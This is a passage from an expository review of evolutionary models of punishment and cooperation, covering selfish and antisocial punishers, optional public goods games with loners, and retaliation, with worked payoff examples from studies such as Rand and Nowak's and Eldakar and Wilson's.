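that is, when the expected fine exceeds the cost of helping. In the example just given, 2 per cent of punishers would be enough. But punishing spreads only if −k > 0, which means never, as long as it costs anything. The punishers dwindle, and once they are too few to deter anyone, helping disappears as well.

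The difference lies in whom the punisher harms. When helping and punishing are linked, a relative who carries the punishing trait always helps too, so fines fall only on individuals who lack it. When the traits are separate, a relative who shares the punisher's tendency to punish may well be a defector. The punisher then fines its relatives along with everybody else, and their losses cancel what they gain from reduced competition.

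This result is slightly weaker under stronger selection, where a costly tendency to punish can spread when rare, but only if it increases the punisher's number of surviving offspring by weakening the competition around it. At that stage hardly anybody helps, so nearly all punishers are defectors harming other defectors. Altruistic punishment can spread only after helping has become fairly common for some other reason. Lehmann and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including parents living alongside their grown offspring and individuals recognising their kin. Once helping and punishment are both above a threshold, each favours the other and the whole population becomes strong reciprocators.

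The same reasoning can apply to culture, with recombination as the chance that a young person learns to cooperate from one adult and to punish from another, which is probably not unusual. If many of the young learn from a single teacher, members of a group become culturally more alike, and strong reciprocity spreads more easily. It spreads less easily if people instead copy neighbours with higher payoffs, as in the 2003 simulation by Boyd and colleagues. When Lehmann and colleagues left out conflict between groups, they found that this kind of copying gives strong reciprocity much less support than genetic inheritance does, and that a larger benefit from cooperation reduces that support further. Strong reciprocity in the 2003 simulation must therefore depend almost entirely on conflict between groups.

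Lehmann and colleagues conclude that strong reciprocity needs either kinship, genetic or cultural, or a direct benefit to the punisher, and that it is not an alternative to kin selection. This is a strong claim to base on a model of a simplified population. But the model shows that much of the case for altruistic punishment can depend on an assumption about inheritance that most modellers make without comment.

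### A reply from a lattice

Perhaps the trouble came from treating both traits as all-or-nothing. Nakamaru and Dieckmann (2011), in *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment*, let both vary by degrees, and cooperation flourished. Their population lives on a 30-by-30 grid, with half the sites empty at the start. Each individual interacts only with those on the four neighbouring sites, and its offspring can settle only on an empty one of those sites.

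Every individual inherits a cooperation level, meaning how much it gives its neighbours, and three traits that determine how it punishes. The threshold is the level of cooperation it regards as good enough, and the severity is the fine for someone who gives nothing. Strictness determines how sharply the fine drops around the threshold. If p₀ is the severity, c₀ the threshold and s the strictness, a neighbour who cooperates at level c receives a fine of

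p₀ exp(−(c/c₀)^s).

| Neighbour's cooperation, relative to the threshold | Share of the maximum fine when s = 1 | Share of the maximum fine when s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 0% |

A lenient punisher imposes small fines on generous neighbours and reduced fines on half-hearted ones. A strict punisher imposes the full fine on nearly everyone below the threshold and fines almost no one well above it.

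The simulations begin with no cooperation and no punishment. A little cooperation evolves on the grid even without punishment, because cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours. Punishment then becomes advantageous because it harms the least cooperative individuals nearby and so frees space. Fines make it worthwhile to cooperate more, and as average cooperation rises, punishers need a higher threshold to single out the least cooperative. Cooperation, the threshold and the severity of punishment each drive the others up. Average cooperation stays just above the average threshold, so most individuals still count as cooperators to their neighbours as the threshold rises. Without punishment, cooperation in the same setting levelled off at about 1.6. With punishment it went much higher, and it rose faster when punishment was stricter.

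The process never begins if individuals start out unable to discriminate and strictness evolves slowly. It also stalls if doubling the level of cooperation or punishment multiplies its cost by more than about 2.4, because the extra cost keeps these traits low. If greater cooperation adds very little cost, it evolves on the grid even without punishment, so punishment makes little difference.

Nakamaru and Dieckmann contrast their result with Lehmann and colleagues' model, which they describe as one in which cooperation collapses unless the traits are perfectly linked. But the two models differ in more than the gradual traits. On the grid, each offspring inherits all four traits from a single parent, apart from occasional mutations, so a lineage that punishes and cooperates usually goes on doing both. That is much closer to Lehmann and colleagues' linked case than to their recombining one,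 and it could account for a good part of the difference in results. The grid also has overlapping generations and empty sites to fill, which can sustain some helping before anybody punishes. Lehmann and colleagues had named overlapping generations as one way helping could reach the threshold at which punishment can evolve alongside it.

The grid simulations show that the earlier result depends on how individuals live and reproduce, but they do not refute it. The two models give the same result when everyone in a large population meets everyone else at random. Nakamaru and Dieckmann prove that severity can then only fall, because the only selection pressure on it is the fitness that punishers lose by punishing more severely, and cooperation falls with it.

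### Four strategies, and two ways for payoffs to matter

Nobody on the grid cooperates at first, so the earliest punishers may well be defectors. Nakamaru and Iwasa had already modeled such individuals in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment* (2006). Their model has four strategies: pure cooperators, who never punish; cooperators who punish defectors; pure defectors; and selfish punishers, who defect and punish other defectors.

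In this illustrative example, two players meet, and each can pay 1 to give the other 3. Each can then pay 1 to fine the other 3. The figures below show what the player in each row earns.

| Player | Against a pure defector | Against a selfish punisher | Against a pure cooperator | Against a punishing cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defector | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Selfish punisher | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
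| Pure cooperator | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Punishing cooperator | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Defecting is the best choice in a population of pure defectors but the worst in a population of selfish punishers, where a defector loses 3 or 4 per meeting and a cooperator only 1 or 2. Selfish punishers therefore create conditions that favor cooperators as a side effect. But whatever its partner, a selfish punisher never does better than a pure defector, and it does worse whenever it punishes, so something else has to make up for that loss.

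Nakamaru and Iwasa compared a viability model, in which an individual's payoff affects only its chance of survival, with a fertility model, in which payoff affects only how many offspring the individual has. They found that when the population mixes completely, selfish punishers drive out pure defectors and so help cooperators to evolve in the viability model, but not in the fertility model.

Because the selfish punisher has the lower score in both cases, its advantage must come from how the population replaces individuals that die. A fine that makes a rival more likely to die can open up a place, and the punisher gains if its own offspring are more likely than others to fill it. The size of this gain depends on how local the competition is, as in the earlier calculations. A fine that only reduces a rival's fertility leaves the rival in its place. Nakamaru and Iwasa therefore treat punishment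 as a form of spite and conclude that the advantage of spite varies from model to model.

On a lattice, where individuals interact only with neighbours, selfish punishers helped punishing cooperators spread in both versions. Pure cooperators hindered that spread because they benefit from fines without giving up any payoff to impose them, so they compete with punishing cooperators for the sites that defectors lose through punishment.

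It is unclear whether the viability model is the more realistic one for humans. If people acquire their strategies by copying others, a fine does not remove the victim, though it may make others less likely to copy the victim's strategy. Lehmann and colleagues also object that this analysis and Nakamaru and Iwasa's 2005 lattice analysis both assume overlapping generations, which can favour helping even without punishment, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to punishment.

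### Defection pays for punishing

Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson studied how groups keep selfishness in check. Most work on the subject had focused on altruists doing this. In *Selfish Punishment*, Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson (2007) simulated a population in which altruism and punishment could vary separately. The two became negatively correlated, so most punishers were cheaters. In 2008, Eldakar and Wilson followed this with a model in which altruists and selfish punishers coexist in a stable equilibrium.

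The public goods game described at the start shows why a defector might punish. Suppose two of the four players contribute their 20 tokens and two keep theirs. The pot grows from 40 to 64 and pays everybody 16, so contributors have 16 and free riders have 36. If one free rider spends 4 tokens to fine the other 12, the punisher still has 32, the most in the group. A contributor who did the same would drop to 12, the least in the group. If the fined player then starts contributing, the remaining free rider earns 44 in each later round and the contributors earn 24, so the punisher gains 8 tokens a round, as much as each of the original contributors.

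The equilibrium also has a simple form, which the figures in the table of four strategies can illustrate. This is a stripped-down version, with only pure cooperators and selfish punishers. Let s be the share of selfish punishers, c the cost of helping, b its benefit, k the fee and h the fine. When partners meet at random, the average payoffs are:

- pure cooperator: b(1 − s) − c
- selfish punisher: b(1 − s) − (k + h)s

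Both receive the same help from cooperators. The cooperator always pays c, while the selfish punisher pays only when it meets another of its kind, since each then fines the other. The two do equally well when

s = c/(k + h).

Below that share, selfish punishers rarely meet one another and do better than cooperators, so they increase. Above it, they lose so much by punishing one another that they decline. The mixture is therefore stable if c is less than k + h. With c = 1, k = 1 and h = 3, selfish punishers make up a quarter of the population, and both types have an average payoff of 1.25.

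A cooperator who also punished would average only 1 in this population, because it would give up payoff both to help and to fine. Eldakar and Wilson describe the arrangement as a division of labour, in which nobody has to do both. Binghamton University, where they worked, explained that altruists let selfish punishers exploit them, and in return the selfish punishers restrain other cheats. Eldakar and Wilson also suggested that the best groups might include a few such "devils". A group of only cooperators would do better in this example, averaging 2 rather than 1.25, but it would not last, because a defector who joined would earn 3 against every cooperator it met. Without punishers, the group ends up with nobody cooperating and an average of 0.

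The scheme is vulnerable to pure defectors, which would average 1.5 in the mixed population because they exploit cooperators as selfish punishers do but pay no fees. Pure defectors would then replace the selfish punishers, fines would become rarer, and the cooperators would lose their protection. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, except that the free riders are now defectors who leave the punishing to other defectors. It would seem to defeat the scheme unless something outweighs the pure defectors' advantage over selfish punishers, which is 0.25 in the example.

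Wilson's answer, according to Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters*, is competition between groups, because altruistic groups are more likely to survive. A group that loses its selfish punishers here falls from 1.25 to 0, which gives selection between groups a large difference to act on. The selfish punisher is therefore less of a departure from the 2003 model of Boyd and colleagues than it first appears, because it still depends on group selection to protect those who punish from those who do not. Local competition could provide some of this protection, as in Nakamaru and Iwasa's viability model, and so could repeated play, if fined rivals began to cooperate with the punisher.

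Eldakar and Wilson also found that selfish punishers become fewer as punishing takes less from the punisher. The simplified version can't show this because it leaves out cooperators who punish. When these cooperators lose almost nothing by fining, they add to the number of people a defector has to fear. Once punishers of every kind exceed a share of c/h, or one third in the example, defecting no longer brings a gain. Wilson mentions ostracism and gossip as ways of keeping people in line that take little from the punisher. If most enforcement in human groups is of this kind, selfish punishers are less needed, and they would matter most where punishing is dangerous or takes a lot from the punisher.

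### From selfish to altruistic punishers

In *When hawks give rise to doves*, Eldakar, Gallup and Driscoll (2013) returned to the separate question of how punishment could get started in a population of defectors. They report that punishment invades a selfish population more readily when the punishers are themselves selfish, and that altruistic punishers cannot invade it at all. Once selfish punishers have reduced defection enough for altruism to become established, conditions become ideal for altruistic punishers, and altruists take over the punishing.

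In the figures for the four strategies, a selfish punisher among pure defectors loses 1 in every meeting, while a punishing cooperator loses 2. Selfish punishers therefore need to offset only half as large a loss, whether through local competition or in some other way. If selfish punishers become common, pure cooperators and punishing cooperators both do better than any defector. Cooperation then spreads, and as defectors become scarcer, punishing cooperators lose less and less by punishing, as in the 2003 model.

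This sequence provides a starting point that the 2003 simulation lacked. It would also meet Lehmann and colleagues' condition for helping to spread, yh > c, because that condition depends on how many individuals punish, whether or not they help. The sequence is also consistent with the conclusion that altruistic punishment can evolve only where helping is already common, since selfish punishers would have made it common.

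Altruistic punishers do not take over automatically, however. In the example, cooperators spread until selfish punishers make up a quarter of the population, and at that point a punishing cooperator still does worse than a pure cooperator or a selfish punisher. Altruistic punishers can take over only if the combined share of punishers rises above one third, where a selfish punisher would do better by cooperating. Chance, conflict between groups or a fall in the cost of punishing might raise it that far. Even then, pure cooperators do slightly better than punishing ones as long as any defection remains to be punished, so starting with selfish punishers explains how punishers become common but not how they stay common.

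Princeton University's *From dark hearts comes the kindness of mankind* (2013) presented the research as an account of human morality, in which society's rules against selfishness began when dominant, selfish individuals tried to contain a few competitors. A model that compares strategies can show only that such a history is possible. But the account does improve on Forber and Smead's idea that punishment began as spite, which didn't explain how harming rivals became enforcing rules. A selfish punisher already has a reason to punish defectors rather than cooperators, at least if it lives with the same people for some time, because cooperators supply the cooperation it depends on and other defectors use it up.

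### Wasps, bees and people

Eldakar and colleagues say that selfish punishment occurs in wasps, birds and humans. In the best-known example, described in Scientific American, worker tree wasps lay their own eggs and sting other workers that lay. Binghamton University gave the similar example of worker bees, which stop one another from laying but still lay a few eggs themselves. A worker that lays is a defector because it takes a share of the colony's brood space instead of working for the common brood, and it becomes a selfish punisher when it attacks other layers.

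This description is accurate, but it may not support the model, because the wasps and bees are close relatives and have better reasons to police one another than the model's players do. Honeybee workers help spread their genes by eating one another's eggs, for the reasons given earlier. They also gain by laying, because a worker's relatedness to its own sons is 0.5, twice its relatedness to the queen's sons. Altruists don't have to accept exploitation in return for the policing, and competition between groups isn't needed to maintain it. The case looks more like the selfish punishment in Lehmann and colleagues' analysis, in which the punisher gains by reducing the competition for its own offspring.

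Some of this policing may not be punishment. Raihani and Bshary start from Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition, in which the victim of a cheat accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher. Stinging another worker might meet this definition if it makes her stop laying eggs. Eating an egg removes the product of the cheating whether or not the cheat changes her behaviour, and the eater loses very little by doing it. Still, policing shows that an animal can enforce a rule that it breaks, and that enforcement by rule-breakers can coexist with a great deal of cooperation.

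The evidence from people is more direct but limited. According to Binghamton University, Eldakar and Wilson got the idea of selfish punishment from a study in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheats. The one-shot experiment in which free riders punished as much as cooperators is also consistent with selfish punishment, but in Fehr and Gächter's experiment cooperators did most of the punishing. The negative correlation in the 2007 simulation therefore doesn't hold for people in general. Selfish punishers seem to be a minority of human punishers, but that is still enough to matter, because the models sometimes require only a few of them.

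Defectors who punish other defectors weaken the inference from punishment to altruism. An individual that punishes a defector at its own expense may not cooperate or belong to a line selected for helping others, and it may be punishing to create better conditions for its own cheating. Cooperators still benefit, because a defector deciding whether to contribute faces the same fine whether or not the punisher also defects. Selfish punishers can therefore sustain cooperation when altruists could not bear the burden of punishment by themselves. This works only if they fine defectors and leave cooperators alone, which these models assume rather than allowing natural selection to determine.

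## What happens when cooperators can be punished too?

Most earlier models of punishment ruled out fines on cooperators in advance. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, explain that punishing a cooperator seemed to make no sense. A self-interested player gains nothing from it, it can hardly encourage contributions, and economic theories that allow for a taste for fairness predict that nobody will do it. It was also rare in Western laboratory experiments, except when players took revenge on people who had fined them. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, report that most models still exclude strategies that punish cooperators.

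Experiments in other countries have since found a lot of antisocial punishment, some of it in the first round, before players had anything to avenge. Leaving it out would weaken the theory even without that evidence, because a model in which only cooperators can punish cannot show whether punishment helps cooperation or only helps those who can punish.

### A game that players can refuse

Rand and Nowak started from a model that had seemed to explain how punishers first become common. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) modeled a population of 100 in which groups of five form at random. Each group member can join a public goods game or stay out. Those who stay out, called loners, earn a small fixed income σ, like someone who gathers mushrooms instead of joining a hunt. Those who join contribute either c or nothing to a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared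 only among them. If only one person joins, there is no game and that person also receives σ.

In the main example, c is 1, r is 3 and σ is 1. Players in a group of five earn 2 each if all contribute and 0 if all defect, while a loner earns 1 whatever the others do.

Without punishment, these payoffs produce a cycle. In a group with four contributors and one defector, the defector earns 2.4 and each contributor earns 1.4, so defectors take over and everybody's income falls to 0. Loners, who have a safe income of 1, then replace the defectors. Once most people are loners, the few who still join the game play in groups of two or three. In a pair, a contribution of 1 grows to 3 and returns 1.5 to the contributor, so the contributor gains and cooperators spread. Groups then grow, defecting becomes profitable again, and the cycle restarts. Hauert and colleagues calculated that the population spends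 39 per cent of its time as cooperators, 13 per cent as defectors and 48 per cent as loners.

They then added punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. The population now consists of punishers 72 per cent of the time. Without the option of staying out, it consists of defectors practically all the time. Loners help punishers spread because groups are small when loners are common, so punishers have few defectors to fine. Once punishers fill the population, a single defector collects 2.4 from the pot but loses 4 in fines.

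Second-order free riders can still replace punishers by chance, and cooperation then collapses. But loners then return, which gives punishers another opportunity to spread. Hauert and colleagues also found that when punishers fined loners as heavily as defectors, the punishers' share of the time fell from 72 to 40 per cent.

### All 24 strategies

Rand and Nowak kept this game but removed the restriction on who can punish whom. A player contributes, defects or stays out, and decides separately whether to punish contributors, defectors and loners. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies, compared with four in Hauert and colleagues' model.

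The calculation assumes that new strategies appear very rarely, so the population nearly always follows a single strategy, and a newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. In a population of N, a single newcomer with strategy A takes over from residents with strategy B with probability

1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and i from 1 to k. Here fᵢ is e raised to the power of A's average payoff when i individuals use A, and gᵢ is the same quantity for B. If the two strategies always earn the same, every ratio is 1 and the newcomer succeeds one time in N. From these probabilities, Rand and Nowak worked out how much time the population spends with each strategy. They did this for 100,000 random combinations of r, σ, the fee and the fine, and averaged the results.

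| Share of time (per cent, rounded) | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | All 24 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34 | 87 | 34 |
| Defectors | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| Loners | 48 | 8 | 37 |

Punishment raises cooperation from 34 to 87 per cent when only cooperators can punish, but does not increase it when everyone can. With all the strategies available, cooperators made up less than half of the population in more than 98 per cent of the parameter combinations.

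Each type is especially vulnerable to one kind of invader and can use fines to keep it out. The figures below are for a single invader in a group with four residents, using the main example's fee of 0.3 and fine of 1.

| Residents | Their usual payoff | Likely invader | Invader's payoff if residents don't punish | Invader's payoff if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2 | Defector | 2.4 | −1.6 |
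| Defectors | 0 | Loner | 1 | −3 |
| Loners | 1 | Cooperator | 1, rising to 2 beside another cooperator | −3 |

Punishment therefore protects whichever type is already common. The protection doesn't last, because residents who don't punish earn as much as the rest until an invader appears, and their numbers can grow by chance. The next type in the cycle then takes over, much as it would without punishment. The three most successful strategies each punish only their likely invader: cooperators who fine defectors (21 per cent of the time), defectors who fine loners (20 per cent) and loners who fine cooperators (22 per cent).

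In Rand and Nowak's model, strategies that punish their own kind almost disappear, including selfish punishers. In the models where selfish punishers do well, they rely on local competition or conflict between groups. Rand and Nowak's population, in which everyone mixes freely, has neither.

Loners also do about four fifths of the antisocial punishment. Defectors have little reason to punish cooperators, who are no threat to them. In Rand and Nowak's model, loners are easier to replace if they don't punish those who play the game, though Rand and Nowak admit that such punishment may seem odd from people who avoid it.

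Rand and Nowak describe punishment here as self-interested, which is true of a punishing type as a whole but doubtful for the individual punisher. Harming one rival in a population of 100 leaves the punisher worse off relative to the rest. A loner who lets other loners do the fining always does slightly better than they do, so each type has its own second-order free riders. Punishing loners are common because a population of them is hard to invade and so lasts a long time. When Rand and Nowak let new strategies appear more often, with a probability of 1 in 100 at each update, different types met more frequently and the disadvantage of punishing began to have an effect. Strategies that fine cooperators fell from 40 to 25 per cent of the population, although cooperation stayed at 34 per cent. In a model where neighbours interact, *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the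 effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) finds that such free riding can even help cooperators.

### Why stronger punishment doesn't help

In Rand and Nowak's model, cooperation is high only where fines are almost negligible and the public good is very productive. Contributing costs 1, and the average fine was 0.11 in the parameter combinations where cooperation exceeded 65 per cent, compared with 7.45 over all combinations. If punishment deterred free riders and did little else, larger fines should instead produce more cooperation.

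An example with r = 4.5, σ = 1 and a fine of 0.11 suggests why. A contribution of 1 returns 0.9 to the contributor, so a defector among four punishing cooperators gains 0.1 by not contributing but loses 0.44 in fines. A tiny fine is therefore enough to protect cooperators. It does not protect defectors, because a loner among four of them still earns 0.56 after their fines, while they earn 0. It protects loners only until two cooperators meet in a group with three punishing loners, where the cooperators earn 3.5 each from the game and lose 0.33 in fines. With a fine of 7, all three types can keep their invaders out. The population then changes mainly when non-punishers replace punishers by chance, and it spends roughly a third of the time in each type, whatever the public good is worth.

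Laboratory results seem to contradict the model, since players contribute more when each unit spent on punishment inflicts a larger fine. Rand and Nowak reanalysed two experiments that varied this ratio and found that the effect was absent in the first round and took several rounds to appear. They attribute it to learning within the experiment, whereas their model concerns the intuitions people bring with them. This reply is reasonable, but it means that very little laboratory behaviour can be evidence for or against the model.

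### Would-be loners in the laboratory

Nearly all public goods experiments are compulsory, so they contain no loners, yet some participants still fine cooperators. Rand and Nowak ran their calculation again without the option of staying out. Cooperation all but vanished, and the population spent half its time as defectors who never punish and half as defectors who fine cooperators. The split was even because the two strategies earn the same when there are no cooperators to fine. So under the rules most experimenters use, the model predicts neither the cooperation nor the punishment that they see.

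Rand and Nowak's solution is that people bring habits to the laboratory that suit a world where joint projects are often optional. If so, many low contributors in a compulsory game should prefer to opt out if they can, and the people who opt out of optional games should be the ones who punish cooperators in compulsory games.

To test the first prediction, they recruited 124 people in October 2010 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the main condition, 73 people could either join a four-person game, where they could contribute up to 40 cents to a pot that doubled, or take a sure 50 cents. About a third took the 50 cents. All 73 then decided how much to contribute in a compulsory version with new partners. Those who had opted out gave about 20 cents on average and the others about 30. The remaining 51 people played only the compulsory game and gave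 about as much as the main group, so the earlier choice did not seem to affect contributions.

The second experiment, with 196 people, added punishment to the compulsory game. Participants could pay 4 cents to fine a group member 12, or 8 cents to fine them 24, and stated in advance what they would do to someone who contributed each possible amount. The quarter who had opted out of the optional game spent an average of about 2.4 cents on fines for each possible contribution that matched or exceeded their own, twice as much as the rest. They also spent more on fining those who gave the full 40 cents, even after Rand and Nowak controlled for how little these participants had contributed.

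Both predictions held, though the support is limited. People who opted out punished low contributors just as much as everyone else, whereas in the model most loners who punish target only cooperators. The pattern looks more like a general readiness to punish than defence against one invader. The experiments show only that two tendencies go together, and both could come from something else, such as distrust of strangers or dislike of the other players. Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary and accept that other explanations are possible.

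### Neighbours and groups

In Rand and Nowak's model, anyone can meet anyone. Many of the best results for altruistic punishment come from populations in which individuals deal mainly with neighbours or fellow group members, and the outcome might be different there.

Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki had already studied interactions between neighbours in 2010, using the kind of lattice on which Nakamaru and Iwasa had found that selfish punishers helped punishing cooperators to spread. According to *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014), once antisocial punishment was possible, cooperative mutants could no longer invade a population of defectors in the version of the model where payoffs affect survival.

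Punishing cooperators can be an advantage on a lattice because an individual competes with the neighbours it can harm. In the earlier example, helping uses up 1 and gives the neighbour 3, while fining uses up 1 and takes 3 from the neighbour, so two punishing cooperators earn 2 each. If one of them starts to fine cooperators as well, its own payoff falls to 1 but its neighbour's falls to −1, which gives it an advantage in competing for space. According to *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (Wolff, 2012), the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the 2010 model is to defect and punish everybody.

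Wolff objects that nobody in such a world would gain from living in a community, because its members only destroy one another's resources. The model does look wrong as a picture of human society. But its main use is to test earlier lattice models, and it shows that their success depended on which strategies they included.

Group structure seemed more likely to protect cooperation. Rand and his coauthors had suggested that selection between groups should favour those whose members cooperate and work against those whose members punish cooperators. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) tested this in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*. In their model, a population of 500 divides at random into groups of n members. Each group reproduces for T generations, growing faster the fitter its members are. Everyone then returns to a common pool, which shrinks back to 500, and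 new groups form. Members can be cooperators or defectors, and either type may or may not punish the other. All four strategies start out equally common.

A cooperator gives up 0.1 and produces a benefit of 0.9 that the group shares. A punisher loses up to 0.1, depending on how many of the others are targets, and a target loses up to 0.5, depending on how many of the others are punishers. When groups last one generation, cooperation takes over only in small groups.

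| Who can punish | Group size at which cooperation takes over |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Below 9 |
| Only cooperators, who fine defectors | Below 14 |
| Only defectors, who fine cooperators | Below 7 |
| Both | Below 9 |

In groups of fewer than nine, a cooperator's own share of the benefit is larger than the 0.1 it gives up, so cooperating is not a sacrifice. Punishment by cooperators extends cooperation to groups where it is a sacrifice, but punishment by defectors cancels this effect. This was true whether the fine was five times the fee or equal to it.

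When groups stay together for longer, cooperators have a better chance. A group that starts with enough punishing cooperators gets rid of its defectors and then grows quickly, so its members make up much of the next pool. Against defectors who don't punish, punishing cooperators do better once they exceed one third of the group. Against defectors who do, Powers and colleagues' formula for large groups puts the threshold at

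(C + K + P) / 2(P + K),

where C is the cost of cooperating, K the cost of punishing and P the cost of being punished. With the values above, this comes to seven twelfths, or 58 per cent. Fewer groups start above the higher threshold, especially large ones, whose make-up is always close to that of the whole population. Antisocial punishment therefore greatly reduces the range of group sizes in which cooperation survives, but it does not eliminate cooperation. As in Rand and Nowak's model, the harm to cooperation grows with the fine. When the fine was less than four times the fee, antisocial punishers made no difference to the range.

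This result weakens the case for group selection but doesn't settle it, because conflict between groups, as in the 2003 model of Boyd and colleagues, might still select strongly enough to overcome antisocial punishers. It's also unclear why anyone would punish cooperators, since defectors who leave the punishing to others do better in the model than those who punish. Powers and colleagues don't explain this, though they suggest that antisocial punishers might gain something the model leaves out, such as status.

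### Frequent experimentation

People try out new behaviour all the time, including behaviour that does badly, although it is convenient to assume that new strategies appear only rarely. In 2009, Traulsen and colleagues concluded that frequent experimentation sustains altruistic punishment by constantly supplying new punishers. Hauser and colleagues repeated the analysis with every strategy available, in populations of 100 and groups of five.

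In the extreme case, people choose strategies almost at random. Suppose that r is 3, the fee is 0.3 and the fine is 1. A defector keeps a contribution of 1 but gives up a return of 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4. If there are only three strategies (defect, contribute, or contribute and fine defectors), each accounts for a third of the population. A defector then meets 1.33 punishers on average among its four partners and loses 1.33 in fines, far more than the 0.4 it gained. Contributors do better than defectors even if they also punish, which lowers their payoff by another 0.4 on average.

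With all eight strategies of the compulsory game, half the population fines defectors and half fines cooperators. Whether or not they contribute, players lose 2 in fines on average and spend the same on fining others. The fines on defectors and cooperators cancel exactly, so defectors are again ahead by 0.4. Hauser and colleagues found the same cancellation in the optional game. In their simulations, punishment also failed to promote cooperation at less extreme rates of experimentation, whatever the strength of selection. Punishing did worse than chance when experimentation was frequent, as expected if it only looks self-interested when different types rarely meet.

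### When the punished strike back

In all these models, people punish others for contributing, defecting or staying out, but they can't respond to being punished. Yet revenge is the most common reason for fining a cooperator in Western experiments. Janssen and Bushman added retaliation to the standard models of altruistic punishment in 2008. According to the Computational Model Library's entry for their program, *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation*, cooperation and altruistic punishment do not evolve in larger populations once the punished can retaliate.

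Wolff's complaint is that their model simply contains people who retaliate, in a setting where retaliation could never have evolved. His own model gives them a reason. Groups of three play a public goods game repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance that the game ends. Each round has a stage for contributing, one for punishing and one for striking back. Wolff chose four strategies that resemble behaviour in experiments:

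- A conditional cooperator contributes as long as at least one other member did so in the previous round.
- A punishing cooperator also fines anyone who doesn't contribute, but gives up punishing as soon as somebody retaliates.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody fines it, and then becomes a conditional cooperator.
- A retaliator never contributes and always strikes back.

In Wolff's main example, contributing costs 1 and gives each of the other two members 2. A fine of 1.5 costs the punisher 0.5. A retaliator who joins two punishing cooperators is fined by both and fines both in return, which costs it 4 in the first round. After that, its partners stop fining it and continue to cooperate with each other. Because the retaliator saves 1 in every round by not contributing, it comes out ahead if the game lasts more than four rounds on average. If the game is likely to be shorter,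 a population of punishing cooperators can keep retaliators out.

When the game averages five rounds, retaliators invade, but cooperation doesn't disappear. Without mutation, the population can settle with conditional cooperators making up half its members and a mixture of retaliators and reluctant cooperators making up the rest. Half the players contribute in the first round and 37.5 per cent in later rounds, because conditional cooperators without a cooperating partner stop contributing.

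The punishers have vanished by then, but they may have been needed to reach that point. In this example, conditional cooperators can spread among defectors only once they exceed one sixth of the population. Punishers help them pass that threshold because punishers can invade a population of reluctant cooperators, who start cooperating after a single fine. If new strategies keep appearing at a rate of 1 per cent, some punishers remain, and contributions rise to 60 per cent in the first round and 53 per cent in later rounds. In games of intermediate length, the population instead alternates between short periods of cooperation and longer periods of defection.

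Cooperation survives here because people meet repeatedly and respond to what their partners do. Punishment can start or increase cooperation, but it can't maintain full cooperation if there is any mutation. Strong fines are an advantage, unlike in Rand and Nowak's model, because only cooperators can punish first. In the example where Wolff made the fine smaller than the cost of contributing, defectors took over.

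Wolff left out people who fine cooperators without provocation because Western experiments designed to separate them from retaliators hadn't found any. He acknowledges that no comparable experiments had been run in places where antisocial punishment is common. Rand and Nowak stress that people in those places fine cooperators even in the first round. This suggests that revenge is not the whole explanation, unless people are retaliating in advance against the fines they expect.

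### How far the refutation goes

These models show that the power to punish does not favour cooperation in general. The jump from 34 to 87 per cent comes from a rule about who can punish whom, and that rule does not follow from evolutionary theory. Anyone who credits punishment with the evolution of cooperation has to explain why cooperators would punish more, or more effectively, than other people.

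The models don't show, however, that fines on contributors and fines on defectors always balance out. In Hauser and colleagues' model, they cancel exactly because newcomers choose every strategy with the same probability, including strategies that few people seem to use in most experiments. In Rand and Nowak's second experiment, participants spent about 2.5 cents on average to fine someone who contributed nothing and about 1.4 cents to fine someone who contributed everything. Even a modest imbalance could matter. In the example of random strategies, defecting brings a gain of 0.4 and each player has four partners, so contributors do better if the share of people who fine defectors exceeds the share who fine contributors by more than ten percentage points. Players' experimentation with strategies would have to keep renewing that imbalance, because selection works against both kinds of punishers.

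The results may also depend on the size of each evolutionary step, as *Strict or Graduated Punishment* (2013) points out. In most models with antisocial punishment, a single mutation can turn a cooperator into a defector, or someone who never punishes into a full punisher, but in this paper's model offspring differ only slightly from their parents. The paper suggests that a population that already punishes defectors firmly might continue to do so, while one that starts without punishment might develop differently.

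Fining cooperators can also help cooperation, depending on who does it and why. Antoci and Zarri (2011), in *Punish and Perish?*, analysed a game between pairs of players and found that people who punish only defectors die out when there are cooperators who don't punish. If they also fine those cooperators, they survive, presumably because the fines remove the advantage of leaving punishment to others. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* reports that cooperation can benefit when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate with everyone, including defectors. Rand and Nowak's strategies don't allow either kind of punishment, because a player who fines cooperators has to fine all of them.

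## What can protect cooperation from the punishment of cooperators?

When every type of player can fine every other, the fines tend to cancel out and cooperation gains little from them. Cooperators can benefit only if punishing defectors is more rewarding than punishing cooperators. Theorists have found several ways this can happen, each of which depends on an added assumption about whom players can punish, whom they meet, or what they know.

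### Putting loners out of reach

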